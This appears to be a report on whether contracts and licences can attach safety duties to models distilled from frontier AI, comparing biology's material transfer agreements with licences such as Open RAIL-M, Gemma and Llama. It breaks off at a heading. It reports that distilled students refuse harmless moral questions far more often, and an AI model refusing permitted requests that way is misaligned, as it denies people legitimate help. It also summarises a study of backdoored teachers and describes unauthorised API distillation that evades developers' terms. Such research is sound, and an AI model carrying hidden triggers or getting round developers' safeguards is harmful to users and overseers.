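# Can contracts carry safety obligations to models distilled from frontier AI systems?

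## Distillation and the obligations a contract could attach to it

Distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The finished student is called a distilled model. The student learns from the teacher's outputs or internal signals, and it need not contain any of the teacher's weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. A company can therefore transfer much of a large model's ability to a small, cheap one without having a copy of the large one.

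Distillation creates a legal difficulty for developers of the strongest ("frontier") models, who attach conditions to their use, such as a ban on weapons work or disinformation. A copy of the weights is plainly the developer's product, but a student model has new weights, and whether the conditions apply to it depends largely on what the developer wrote into a contract and whom that contract binds. Biologists have faced a similar question for decades. A laboratory that sends out a cell line or a mouse strain usually includes a material transfer agreement, a contract that sets terms for using the material and sometimes for what the recipient makes with it.

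### How a student learns from a teacher

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Building on earlier work that compressed many models into one, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), gave distillation its name and its standard form. Their version of the softmax has a temperature, T:

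qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i and qᵢ its probability. Suppose the teacher is given "She took the dog to the" and has only three candidates for the next word: "vet" with a logit of 4, "park" with 2 and "bank" with 0. At temperature 1 the probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At temperature 2 they are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The order is the same, but the less likely words now have high enough probabilities for a student to learn from them. Much of the teacher's knowledge is in those small probabilities. Hinton and his co-authors gave the example of an image classifier that has a tiny chance of mistaking a BMW for a garbage truck, and a far smaller chance of mistaking it for a carrot.

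Training runs the same text through both models at the same raised temperature and compares their probabilities using the cross-entropy, H(p, q) = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ, where p is the teacher's distribution and q is the student's. For a given teacher, the cross-entropy is smallest when the two distributions match. Training adjusts each of the student's logits in proportion to the gap p − q. If the student starts with a probability of one third on each word, the gaps at temperature 2 are +0.33 for "vet", −0.09 for "park" and −0.24 for "bank". An ordinary training example, with "vet" as the one right answer, would lower the logits for "park" and "bank" equally, so the student would not learn that people also take dogs to parks.

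If the engineer also knows the correct answer, the full loss includes it:

L = (1 − λ) · T² · H(p, q), both at temperature T, + λ · H(correct answer, q), at temperature 1

The factor T² is there because the gradients from the soft part shrink as 1/T². Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with a small λ. Recent work on language models often uses a simpler mixture. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026), for example, weights the two parts equally.

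On a standard set of handwritten digits, the 2015 paper's large network made 67 test errors, and a smaller network trained alone and without regularisation made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's soft probabilities. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training material. After they corrected a single bias setting, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. This result is awkward for anyone drafting a contract, because the smaller network gained an ability that was not in any particular item it received.

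Reading a teacher's logits normally requires access to its weights. Most customers of a frontier model have only an API, a paid interface that lets them send prompts to a model on the developer's servers and get text back. They can train a student on that text, treating each word the teacher wrote as the right answer. A teacher that finished the sentence about the dog a hundred times would write "vet" about 87 times, "park" about 12 times and "bank" once or twice. Training on all hundred sentences pushes the student, on average, toward the same probabilities it would have learned from the logits at temperature 1. Sampled text is a noisier signal than the logits, so the distiller needs more queries.

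The noise matters most for behaviour that rarely appears. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) tested teachers with a planted backdoor, a hidden trigger that almost always made them refuse. Students trained on sampled sequences inherited little of the backdoor, while students trained on logits could inherit much more.

### Four routes to a student

Developers authorise some distillation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, separates authorised from adversarial distillation in its brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes frontier laboratories routinely distilling their own models into cheaper versions for customers. A developer is in its strongest position when it lets a customer distil its model on its own platform, because it knows who the customer is, has a signed agreement with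 them and may be able to keep the student model on its own servers.

A second route starts from downloadable weights. Anyone who has the file can run the teacher privately and read every logit without the developer knowing. Budathoki and colleagues did this for research with published Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. A student made this way can derive from more than one developer's model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B took its reasoning style from DeepSeek's R1 and its starting weights from Alibaba's Qwen, so both developers' licences could apply to it.

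Distillation through an API in breach of the developer's terms is the route that has drawn the most attention, since a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese developers of it. Henderson and Lemley, in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), found that many companies forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs. Because these terms forbid the distilled model altogether, they set no safety conditions for it. *DistillGuard* (2026), a study of technical defences, estimates that replicating a model's capabilities can take as few as a few thousand queries, costing tens of dollars. It also points out that a single distillation query looks like any other. Developers therefore look for patterns across many accounts. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), early evidence suggests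 that its newer methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%.

The last route requires no dealings with the developer. Customers and researchers collect a model's answers for ordinary reasons, and some publish the collection. Someone else can then download the file and train on it without opening an account or accepting any terms.

### Whether safety behaviour survives

A developer would have less need of a contract if distilled models reliably inherited refusals from the models they were trained on. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 post that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but independent measurements roughly support it, with some exceptions.

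The most direct test comes from Zhang, Liu and colleagues, who tried to transfer refusals on purpose in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026). They sent about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini through its API, which does not reveal logits, and trained three open models on the answers. None of the three became safer, and two became clearly less safe. On 3,150 other harmful prompts, the teacher gave unsafe answers 3.1% of the time. Google's Gemma-2-2B went from 5.0% before training to 21.6% after it, and Qwen3-8B from 5.7% to 8.3%. Llama-3-8B went from 12.5% to 13.9%, which was not a statistically significant rise. The researchers attributed part of the increase to careful, nuanced answers that came close to being unsafe, which made up about a third of the teacher's replies. Removing them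 reduced the increase and in some cases reversed it.

Harmless training data can do similar damage. When Budathoki and colleagues distilled a Llama student on ordinary instruction-following examples, its rate of complying with harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark rose from 12.18% to 39.75%. Ordinary training on the same examples raised the rate to 22.50%, and the two methods did about equal harm to their Qwen student. The result also depended on how the training examples were formatted. Without the control markers that frame a chat, distillation barely changed the Qwen student's rate, which went from 17.69% to 17.81%. It is hard to imagine a licence that regulates such details.

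A student can also pass its tests at release and fail later. In *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), Shang, Zhang and colleagues started with a small teacher whose developers had built safety into its earliest training. They used two methods to distill it into students of the same size, then fine-tuned every model (trained it further on a narrow task) on school mathematics problems. The figures are the average share of harmful requests that succeeded.

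| Model | Before maths training | After maths training |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.16% | 0.80% |
| Student trained along text the teacher wrote | 0.31% | 15.47% |
| Student that wrote its own text, with the teacher correcting each token | 0.16% | 5.16% |
| Same starting model, ordinary safety training, no distillation | 2.58% | 14.16% |

The student trained on the teacher's text looked almost as safe as the teacher, but after further training on arithmetic it was no safer than a model that had not been distilled from the teacher. On-policy distillation is more durable, but it requires the teacher's probabilities for text the student generated, which a customer who gets only text from an API cannot obtain. A developer that distils together with a customer could supply those probabilities and make on-policy distillation a condition of the contract.

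Results for other kinds of behaviour are mixed. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared models distilled from reasoning teachers with the ordinary versions of the same models. Toxicity barely changed, and the distilled models leaked less private information. But they gave stereotyped answers more often (10.50% against 4.91%) and refused 32% of harmless moral questions, compared with about 0.5% for the ordinary versions. Censorship also seems to transfer poorly. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reported on tests by the company CTGT in which a Chinese teacher's censorship did not carry over to its students, and suggested that other guardrails may be lost as easily. Unwanted traits can pass to students through data that looks clean. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*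 (2026) builds on a 2025 finding that students pick up a teacher's hidden traits even from training data unrelated to those traits.

All of these measurements come from small students; the largest in the four studies with detailed figures had about 14 billion parameters. A student close to frontier scale might retain more. Still, a developer cannot count on training to pass its safety rules on to a student.

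### The obligations and the chain

This report considers five obligations that a contract could attach to distillation. A usage restriction forbids certain uses of the student, such as weapons work or unapproved clinical use. A duty of notice requires the distiller to tell the developer that the student exists, and perhaps to tell users where it came from. A duty to test requires the distiller to check the student's safety before release, and the maths result above suggests repeating the check whenever someone trains the model further. An audit right lets the developer inspect the distiller's records, systems or models. A withdrawal duty requires the distiller to stop using or distributing the student if something goes wrong.

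A company can obey the usage restriction by doing nothing, even if it has never heard of the developer. The other four obligations require somebody to act and spend money, and most also require knowing whom to report to.

An example with four companies shows where each obligation could fail. Developer A owns the teacher, T. Company B signs a contract with A and distils a student, S1, from T. Company C downloads S1 from B and distils a second student, S2, from it. Company D finds a public dataset of T's outputs, trains its own model on it, and never deals with A.

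The law is simplest between A and B. A contract is an exchange of promises, and if B breaks one, A can sue. C is harder to bind because of a rule called privity: a contract normally binds only those who agreed to it. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* applies the rule to AI terms of service: "A contractual prohibition binds only those who are legally party to it." The usual remedy is a flow-down clause, which obliges B to impose the same conditions on anyone to whom it passes S1. If B does so, C has made promises of its own, but it may have made them to B, and A may or may not be able to enforce them directly. If B fails to do so, A has a claim against B and perhaps none against C. A clause about S1 also may not cover S2, since licences differ on whether a distilled model counts as derived from its teacher.

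The owner of a property right, such as a patent or copyright, can sue an infringer who never promised anything. If A held such a right in whatever passes from T to its students, the length of the chain would matter much less. Henderson and Lemley argue that AI companies probably own neither their models nor their models' outputs in this sense, which would leave the companies relying mostly on contract. D has promised nothing to anyone, so a claim against D would have to rest on a right that does not depend on a promise.

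## How contracts define a derivative

A contract can attach a safety obligation to a distilled model only if its wording covers that model. Lawyers usually handle this with a definition near the start, and later clauses on use, notice or deletion apply only to what the definition covers. Material transfer agreements and AI model licences both contain such definitions.

### The four categories in biology

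Biologists' standard contract for sharing materials is NIH's *Uniform Biological Material Transfer Agreement* (UBMTA, 1995). An institution signs it once, and a short letter then covers each shipment of cells, mice or DNA. *Use and Misuse of Material Transfer Agreements* (Bubela, Guebert and Mishra, 2015) reports that 532 institutions, most of them American, had signed by early 2015.

The UBMTA divides what the recipient ends up with into four categories. Progeny are unmodified descendants of what the provider sent, such as a virus grown from a virus. Unmodified derivatives are working parts of the original or products that it "expresses", such as a protein that a cell makes by following the instructions in a gene. Modifications are things the recipient makes that contain the material. The fourth category, which has no name, covers anything else the recipient makes by using the material that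 does not contain it.

| Category | Example | Owner | Can the recipient pass it on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progeny | Cells grown from the supplied cells | Provider | Not without the provider's consent |
| Unmodified derivatives | An antibody secreted by the supplied cells | Provider | Not without the provider's consent |
| Modifications | A supplied gene inside the recipient's own DNA construct | Recipient, except for the provider's gene inside it | To non-profits for research and teaching, on equally protective terms; commercial transfer needs the provider's consent |
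| Other things made by using the material | A drug found by testing compounds on the supplied cells | Recipient | Yes, freely |

The recipient may use the provider's own material (the original, its progeny and its unmodified derivatives) only for teaching and academic research, and may not use it in people without the provider's written consent. The material must stay in one scientist's laboratory. A colleague at the same university needs the provider's consent to receive any, and the scientist must refer outside requests to the provider, so each new laboratory deals with the provider directly.

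None of this applies to the residual category. NIH explained in the accompanying notice that the UBMTA gives the provider no reach-through rights, meaning no claim on products the recipient develops by using the material. The drafters had debated the definitions intensively, and NIH expected users to refine them over time.

The UBMTA restricts how a recipient can produce something in the residual category. Testing a library of compounds on the supplied cells counts as a commercial purpose and requires a licence. The recipient still owns any drug found this way, so a provider could sue over unlicensed testing but could not attach conditions to the drug.

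### Where a distilled model would fit

Some AI models would be easy to place in these categories. An exact copy of developer A's weights is like progeny. If company B fine-tunes the copy, the result is like a modification because it still contains A's weights in altered form. B owns what it added, while A owns the original material that remains in the model. S1, the student that B distils from A's teacher T, is harder to classify.

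B would argue that S1 contains none of T. Its weights started as random numbers, or came from another company's model, and training changed them without copying any weights from T. On that view, S1 is in the same position as the drug, so B owns S1 and may distribute it without restriction.

A's best argument is that T's outputs are like the antibodies produced by a hybridoma, a cell line that biologists create to make one particular antibody. Under the UBMTA, those antibodies belong to the provider, even though the recipient fed the cells and collected what they secreted. A could argue that a model's answers are likewise a product that T expresses when somebody runs it. If A owned the answers and B built S1 from them, S1 would "incorporate" A's material.

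The argument has two weak points. First, the structure of an antibody follows from the cell's genes, but a model's answer also depends on the prompt, which B wrote. Second, even if the answers belonged to A, A would still have to show that S1 contains them. Training uses each answer to calculate a small change to the weights, and the student does not keep the text, apart from passages it memorises. The network that learned to recognise handwritten 3s without seeing one shows that an ability need not correspond to any one item in the training set.

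The UBMTA's wording favours B on who owns S1, but A's argument about outputs could still give it a claim. If the answers are A's material, B may use them only for teaching and research, and it breaks the contract by training a commercial product on them. A's claim would then cover the training run, but it would not let A impose conditions on S1 itself, such as a usage restriction or a duty of notice.

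Providers who want broader rights can write a broader definition. In *Agreements to Transfer Materials*, the National Cancer Institute warns scientists about agreements that define "materials" to include all derivatives, whether or not they contain any of the original. If the original is a cell line for testing drugs, for example, every drug discovered with the cells could count as the provider's "materials" under such a definition. The Council on Governmental Relations, an association of research universities, advises its members in *Materials Transfer in Academia* (2021) to clarify what "derivatives" means whenever the word appears. A dispute over a cancer treatment shows why.

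### The University of Pennsylvania and St. Jude

In the early 2000s Dario Campana, at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital, developed a chimeric antigen receptor, an artificial protein placed on a patient's immune cells so that they recognise and attack a cancer. After Campana presented the results in December 2003, Carl June of the University of Pennsylvania (Penn) wrote to ask for the DNA construct that encodes the receptor. June wanted to deliver it into cells with a different virus. The two institutions signed a material transfer agreement that month.

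In the later lawsuit, *Trustees of the University of Pennsylvania v. St. Jude Children's Research Hospital*, the federal judge set out the terms of the agreement, which defined the "Material" as the construct, "including any progeny, portions, unmodified derivatives and any accompanying know-how or data" (Dalzell, 2013). Penn could use the material to build its own version for preclinical studies. It could not use the material in humans, and it could not commercialise a product containing it without St. Jude's approval.

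June's laboratory used the polymerase chain reaction, a standard way of copying DNA, to make a new copy of St. Jude's DNA from its own chemical supplies, and it put that copy into its construct. According to Penn, the copy contained no physical part of the original. Its sequence, however, matched St. Jude's at all but one of about 1,500 positions, apart from some short additions at the ends.

In 2007 St. Jude learned that Penn was planning a clinical trial and insisted on a new agreement, which the parties signed in February 2008. It allowed the trial and had a wider commercial clause, which covered products derived from the materials and products that "could not have been produced but for the use of the Materials". The definition of the materials stayed the same.

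The trial went well. June published results in August 2011, and St. Jude objected that the articles did not acknowledge it as the source of the DNA. In the summer of 2012 Penn was negotiating with the drug company Novartis to develop the treatment. St. Jude sued that July for breach of both agreements, and Penn filed its own suit eight days later.

St. Jude and Penn agreed on what was in Penn's construct but disagreed about whether it contained "Material". St. Jude argued that a near-exact copy of the sequence was a "portion", and that the sequence files its scientists had emailed were "know-how" and "data". Penn argued that a portion had to be a physical part. It called its construct a modified derivative and pointed out that the agreement listed only unmodified derivatives.

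Dalzell found both readings reasonable and the contract "facially ambiguous". The parties' behaviour did not resolve the ambiguity, because June sometimes credited St. Jude, or told other laboratories to get its permission before receiving the construct, and at other times did neither. Penn also produced a statement from the head of technology transfer at Johns Hopkins University that agreements like this generally govern tangible materials, not concepts or ideas. In November 2013 the judge left the meaning of the contract for a jury to decide.

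The case settled before a jury decided it. Juno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, had taken control of St. Jude's claims in December 2013. Its *Form 8-K* (2015), a filing with the US securities regulator, gives the settlement terms. Novartis agreed to pay Juno $12.25 million upfront, a mid-single-digit percentage of US net sales, a low double-digit percentage of the royalties it paid Penn on global sales, and further sums as the products reached clinical, regulatory and commercial milestones. Juno shared the money with St. Jude. In return, Novartis received a non-exclusive sublicence to St. Jude's patent on the receptor, and the parties dismissed all claims (Juno Therapeutics, 2015).

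The patent office granted that patent in March 2013, after the contract dispute began, and the settlement payments covered both the patent and contract disputes. Nobody outside the negotiations can tell how much Novartis would have paid on the contract claim alone, which is the only claim a frontier developer would have without a patent on its model.

The definition of a modified derivative did not change when the work moved from preclinical to clinical research, so Bubela and colleagues recommend terms that oblige the parties to renegotiate when the nature of the research changes. More precise vocabulary would also have helped St. Jude, whose agreement covered progeny. The Council on Governmental Relations, writing six years after the settlement, counts copies made by DNA copying as progeny, and St. Jude would have had an easier case if everyone had understood the word that way in 2003.

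Distillation is further from literal copying than Penn's construct, which reproduced a sequence almost letter for letter. S1 reproduces T's behaviour, but its weights need not match T's anywhere, so A would struggle to call S1 a "portion" of T. A definition that included data, as St. Jude's did, would serve A better, because the answers and probabilities that T supplies to a student are data in the ordinary sense.

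### Definitions that name distillation

AI licences have mostly avoided this ambiguity by mentioning distillation explicitly. The Open RAIL-M licence (BigScience, 2022), written for general use, covers "Derivatives of the Model". It defines these as modifications of the model, works based on it, and other models created by transferring patterns from its weights, parameters, activations or output "in order to cause the other model to perform similarly to the Model". Its examples of such transfer are distillation that uses the teacher's internal representations and training on synthetic data that the teacher generated.

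A company that distributes a derivative must write the licence's use restrictions into its own agreement with users and tell them that the restrictions apply. The thirteen restrictions include bans on exploiting minors, on impersonating people without their consent and on giving medical advice. According to the RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, the company can release the derivative under any type of licence that keeps these restrictions. If T carried this licence, B could sell S1 as a closed commercial product, but B's customers would have to promise not to use it for medical advice.

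Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* covers the downloadable Gemma models released before Gemma 4, which has its own licence. Its definition of "Model Derivatives" is nearly word for word the BigScience one, with "operations" in place of "activations", but it adds that "Outputs are not deemed Model Derivatives." Google also claims no rights in what users generate. Excluding outputs is sensible because otherwise a newsletter written with Gemma could arguably be a "work based on Gemma", and its author would have to give every reader a copy of the terms.

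But the exclusion leaves a gap. Suppose B asks a Gemma model 50,000 questions and publishes the answers. Anyone who distributes Gemma or a derivative must pass on the use restrictions and supply the terms, but a file of answers is neither. Company D downloads the file and trains a model on it to match Gemma. D's model fits the definition of a derivative, but nobody had a duty to tell D that.

BigScience also claims no rights in outputs, but its licence says that no use of them can violate its provisions. That gives the licensor an argument against a licensee who uses outputs for a forbidden purpose, but it still puts no notice on the dataset.

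The definition also determines what a licensee must delete after a breach. If Google terminates the agreement, the licensee must stop using Gemma and delete every copy of it and its derivatives. A distiller would therefore have to withdraw S1 as well as the original weights.

Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use*, which covers a group of open models for medical developers, adds rules for a high-risk field. It defines derivatives in nearly the same way as the first set of terms, so a small model that a hospital distilled from one of these models would be a derivative. Anyone who distributes a model or derivative must, where applicable, seek authorisation from the health regulator, including for clinical use, which the terms define as any use in diagnosing or treating patients, including in a research study. Nobody may use a model or derivative in a way that could lead a regulator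 to treat Google as the "manufacturer" of a medical device. If Google reasonably decides that this is likely, it can end the agreement, and the hospital would have to delete its distilled model.

Those terms deal in advance with the step that Penn and St. Jude had to renegotiate. They also come closer than any of the other licences to requiring tests of a student model, since regulators normally want evidence before they approve a device. But the distributor only has to "seek" authorisation, not obtain it, and the clause is not among the use restrictions that the distributor must write into its own agreements. Recipients do get a copy of Google's terms, and a general ban on unlawful use would cover selling a product without legally required approval. A hospital in a country that does not require approval would have much less to comply with.

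### Bans, names and notices

Meta at first took a different approach with its downloadable Llama models. As Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains, the licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 restricted the use of any part of the models, including their responses, to train another AI model. Anyone who trained a student model anyway would breach the licence, but the restriction put no terms on the student, so its users would receive no safety terms.

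The bans that Henderson and Lemley found in many companies' terms have the same weakness. They also depend on whether the student model competes with the developer's product, which is a poor guide to whether it is dangerous. A small model that sorts hospital referrals may not compete with a general-purpose assistant, in which case the ban does not cover it and the hospital can train it without accepting any conditions about clinical use. To impose safety terms on student models, a developer would have to permit some distillation and set conditions on that permission.

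From Llama 3.1 onwards, Meta has permitted developers to use Llama outputs to improve other models. Under the *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), anyone who uses Llama or its outputs to "create, train, fine tune, or otherwise improve an AI model" and distributes that model must begin its name with "Llama". The *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) has the same rule. The rule has no test of purpose or similarity and sets no minimum amount of use. In Meta's example, a developer who generates extra pre-training text with a large Llama model must call the new model "Llama Xxxx".

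This term applies broadly but requires little. Meta reasons that a model trained on Llama's outputs may not be based on Llama or incorporate it, so its developer, unlike the developer of a product containing the weights, does not have to display "Built with Llama". The acceptable use policy is also limited, because it governs only the use of the "Llama Materials", which Meta defines as its own models and documentation. The policy forbids using Llama to run an electricity grid, but on this wording it does not forbid running the grid with a student model that has new weights and learned from Llama's answers. Meta distinguishes things that contain the original from things that do not in essentially the same way as the UBMTA, and under both, people own the derivative works they make.

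Moming Duan, working outside the large companies, tried to combine a broad definition of a derivative with stronger duties in the draft ModelGo Attribution-ShareAlike licence (MG-BY-SA). The licence would require anyone who distributes a derivative to release it under the same licence, and an early version defined derivatives to include both fine-tuned and distilled models. A board member of the Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences, asked whether such a clause could have any effect in copyright law. Duan (2025), in *Output derivatives clause*, then withdrew the draft, citing copyright and the lack of a reliable way to verify that distillation had happened.

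The version in *Output derivatives clause* (Duan, 2026), posted four months later, defines two terms. "Derivative Materials" are modifications, and expressly exclude models trained on outputs. "Extracted Models" covers those, and includes any model that a licensee develops by transferring patterns from the output to achieve similar functional behaviour. Both kinds must stay under the licence. Anyone who distributes an extracted model must also add a prominent notice that it came from the licensed model's outputs. Duan was responding partly to the many datasets on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, that do not name the model that generated them.

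Defining extracted models separately from ordinary derivatives has practical advantages. If a court decided that the licensor has no rights over extracted models, the definition of ordinary derivatives would be unaffected. A drafter could also give each kind its own obligations. For example, a developer might reasonably ask for more testing of a student than of a lightly fine-tuned copy, since students in the experiments lost their safety behaviour during harmless further training. Duan's draft does not set separate obligations, and it contains no usage restrictions. The new wording also does not make distillation easier to detect, so it depends on distillers who are willing to disclose what they did.

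### Testing "perform similarly" on five models

The purpose test that BigScience and Google use looks clear when a company sets out to copy a model, but it is less clear further down the chain. Suppose that T's licence uses that wording and that everyone involved has agreed to it. (C and D may not have, which is a separate problem.) The examples are S1, S2 and D's model from earlier, plus two more models.

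Model M is a merge. Company E takes S1 and an unrelated model U that has the same architecture, and averages their weights one by one:

w(M) = ½ · w(S1) + ½ · w(U)

If a weight is 0.8 in S1 and 0.2 in U, it is 0.5 in M. Model N's developer trained it from scratch on text, 2% of which T wrote.

The table compares the purpose test with three others: the UBMTA's test of whether the product contains the original, Meta's rule about outputs, and the "but for" wording in Penn's second agreement.

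| Model | Contains T? | Made to perform similarly to T? | Made using T's outputs? | Impossible but for T? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1, distilled from T | No | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| S2, distilled from S1 | No | Disputed | Only indirectly | Arguably |
| D's model, trained on a public dataset of T's answers | No | Depends on what D knew | Yes | Depends on how much else D used |
| M, a merge of S1 and U | No | Disputed | Only indirectly | Arguably |
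| N, 2% of its text from T | No | Usually not | Yes | No |

B could argue that even S1 falls outside the definition, because B wanted a cheap model for answering customers' questions and did not care whether it resembled T. The definition lists training on synthetic data as an example, which helps A, but B can reply that the example applies only when the required purpose is present. The best evidence of purpose would be B's own records. If B's engineers scored S1 by how often it agreed with T, the purpose is plain. A purpose test also has the odd result of covering a failed attempt to copy T but not a model that came to resemble T by accident.

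S2 raises two problems. First, C trained it on S1's text, while the definition refers to the output of T. Google partly solves this by defining "Output" to include what a derivative produces, but its definition of a derivative refers to the "Output of Gemma", so each side could cite the wording that favours it. Second, C's purpose was to make a model like S1, and C may never have thought about T. A would answer that B made S1 to behave like T, so copying one means copying the other. That is persuasive if S1 is a general assistant, but less so if S1 only summarises radiology reports, because S2 then resembles T in one narrow skill.

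A might rely instead on the words "works based on the Model", which have no purpose test. C would reply that if those words already covered distilled models, the drafters would not have needed a separate part of the definition for them, and courts tend to avoid readings that make some of the words redundant. A better solution is to redraft the definition to refer to patterns from T "or from any derivative of T", and to performing similarly to either of them. It would then clearly cover S2 and any student of S2.

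The same change would settle most of the argument about M. A merge that used T's own weights would be a modification of T, and neither licence sets a minimum share for modifications. M uses S1's weights instead, so under the existing wording A has to argue about transferred patterns and E's purpose, and E will say that it wanted to combine U's programming skills with S1's medical knowledge. With the wider wording, M would be a modification of a derivative, and E's reasons would not matter.

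Under the purpose test, whether D's model counts as a derivative depends on whether the dataset's page names T as the source. If it does, D can hardly deny that it was training a model to answer as T does. If it does not, D may have thought that people wrote the answers, and nobody can intend to imitate a model without knowing that one is involved. The purpose test therefore works best when somebody upstream has given notice, but the Gemma terms do not require anyone to give notice for a file of outputs.

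The purpose test handles N well, because N's developer collected text from the web, some of it written by T, without intending to copy T. Under Meta's rule, a licensee in that position would have to begin N's name with "Llama". If a second company had the same rule and N's training text also included answers from its models, the developer could not comply with both, since a name can begin with only one word.

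A minimum percentage would be a poor compromise because share of text is a bad measure of what a student learned. Suppose a developer buys 5,000 answers of about 1,000 tokens each from T, which by *DistillGuard*'s estimate could be enough to replicate T's capabilities. Those 5 million tokens would be 0.00005% of a training set of 10 trillion. N's 2% of the same training set would be 200 billion tokens, 40,000 times as much, but N might learn little from it that is particular to T because the text is scattered and nobody chose it to teach a skill. The 5,000 answers would probably be used in a final round of training, where they could be most of the data. A contract would therefore have to specify the stage of training to which the percentage applies, and a distiller could dilute its data to stay below the minimum.

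A definition could instead cover any model whose developer knowingly selected T's outputs, or a derivative's outputs, as training data. It would cover S1 and S2, and also D's model if the dataset named its source. It would not cover N unless N's developer had deliberately selected T's text. Covering M would still require the wider wording on modifications. This test requires evidence of what went into the training set and what the developer knew about it, but not proof of what the developer hoped the student would be like. Much of that evidence would be in the developer's own records, which none of the licences above gives the licensor a right to inspect.

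## Reach-through rights in biology and in AI

The UBMTA gives providers no reach-through rights, but many owners of research tools wanted a claim on the drugs and other products developed with those tools. Biologists spent much of the 1990s arguing about whether anyone should have such a claim. A frontier developer that wants to put conditions on a distilled model is asking for something similar.

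In the 2003 edition of its guide, the Council on Governmental Relations traced royalty claims to a "but for" principle. A tool's owner feels entitled to part of the proceeds from a discovery that would not have happened but for the tool.

### What tool owners asked for, and why

The simplest reach-through right is a royalty on sales of whatever the user eventually brings to market. Some providers instead sought ownership of the user's later discoveries, either by having the user sign them over or by defining "the material" broadly enough to include them. Others left ownership with the user but wanted a licence. The *Report of the National Institutes of Health Working Group on Research Tools* (1998), prepared for the main US funder of biomedical research, drew on interviews with scientists, universities and companies. It describes a typical draft agreement as giving the provider a free, non-exclusive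 licence to the user's discoveries and the first chance to buy an exclusive one.

Many agreements also forbade using a material in any research on which another company had a licensing claim. Combined with a broad definition of the material, this could give the provider something close to a veto over the laboratory's later research. One provider claimed even broader rights over discoveries from unauthorised use, to discourage scientists from going beyond the agreed experiment.

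Tool owners wanted these rights because a research tool's value becomes clear only when someone makes something with it. A patent sometimes solves this problem. The Cohen-Boyer patents on basic recombinant DNA techniques were broad enough to cover later products, so their owners could let researchers use the techniques freely and collect royalties when a product went on sale. But a tool that only helps someone find a drug isn't part of the drug, so its owner can be paid only through the contract for using the tool. A high upfront price would shut out universities and small companies.

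A reach-through royalty moves the cost to the few users who succeed. Suppose an owner could charge 1,000 laboratories $5,000 each and expects one of them to find a drug with lifetime sales of $500 million. A 1% royalty on that drug would bring in the same $5 million, and the other 999 laboratories would pay nothing. Because the owner would wait years for the money, the royalty would have to be higher than 1% to be worth as much as the upfront fees.

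### DuPont and its mice

DuPont tried both ways of charging for Cre-lox, a technique biologists use to learn what a gene does by deleting a stretch of DNA from chosen cells of a mouse. Scientists had been using and sharing it without asking, although DuPont held a valid patent. The National Research Council's *Finding the Path* (1999) describes what happened when DuPont began to set conditions. It first asked universities for a fee far below the $100,000 that some commercial users paid. According to Maria Freire, who ran NIH's technology transfer office, universities balked even at $5,000 a year. DuPont then asked for a share of any products they developed with Cre-lox. Several dozen institutions signed, but NIH did not. The Jackson Laboratory, the world's largest supplier of research mice, refused to stock Cre-lox mice as long as DuPont insisted on the term.

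NIH negotiated an agreement with DuPont, recorded in the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1998) between DuPont and the Public Health Service, of which NIH is part. DuPont dropped its claim on discoveries and let NIH scientists use the patent free of charge for non-commercial research. It offered the same terms to institutions that NIH funds. Russo's *Technology Transfer Pact Could Be A Model for Future Agreements* reports that DuPont also made a separate agreement with the Jackson Laboratory.

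DuPont still controlled how scientists could use and share Cre-lox. They could not use it on plants, to make libraries of altered mouse stem cells, or for the direct benefit of a company. An NIH laboratory that gave a Cre-lox mouse to another non-profit institution had to impose the same limits in a material transfer agreement, forbid further transfer and disclose the patent. The limits covered the mouse and any "progeny or derivatives" that contained the Cre or lox DNA, however indirectly they descended from it. A company that wanted the mouse needed its own licence from DuPont and had to pay a fee.

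The dispute over OncoMouse, a mouse that carries an activated cancer gene, ended in much the same way. Harvard had patented the animal and licensed it exclusively to DuPont, whose terms drew protests from universities and NIH. According to *Managing Innovation*, an article from the law firm Fenwick, the two sides negotiated for four years before agreeing. Under the 1999 *Memorandum of Understanding* between DuPont and the Public Health Service, non-commercial research became free, but nobody could use the mice to test compounds for a company without DuPont's permission.

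Some scientists remained unhappy. DuPont later told CBS News that it had 170 licences with non-profit organisations and 24 commercial agreements. Robert Cardiff, a medical professor at the University of California, Davis, told CBS that most academics used the mice without worrying about DuPont. They ran into trouble when they needed a company to turn their research into a treatment.

In both disputes DuPont gave up its share of later products and kept its conduct terms. That is encouraging for a developer that cares about safety more than revenue, but DuPont had advantages that A lacks. Its limits applied to material containing a piece of DNA that any laboratory could test for, and it had a patent to enforce them with. S1 need not contain any part of T. DuPont's limits also ended when the patents expired. The Cre-lox patents had already expired when Reichman, Ano and Ferguson reviewed the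 agreements in *Research Tools Policies and Practices* (2010). A safety restriction tied to a patent would lapse in the same way, even if the danger remained.

### NIH's rule

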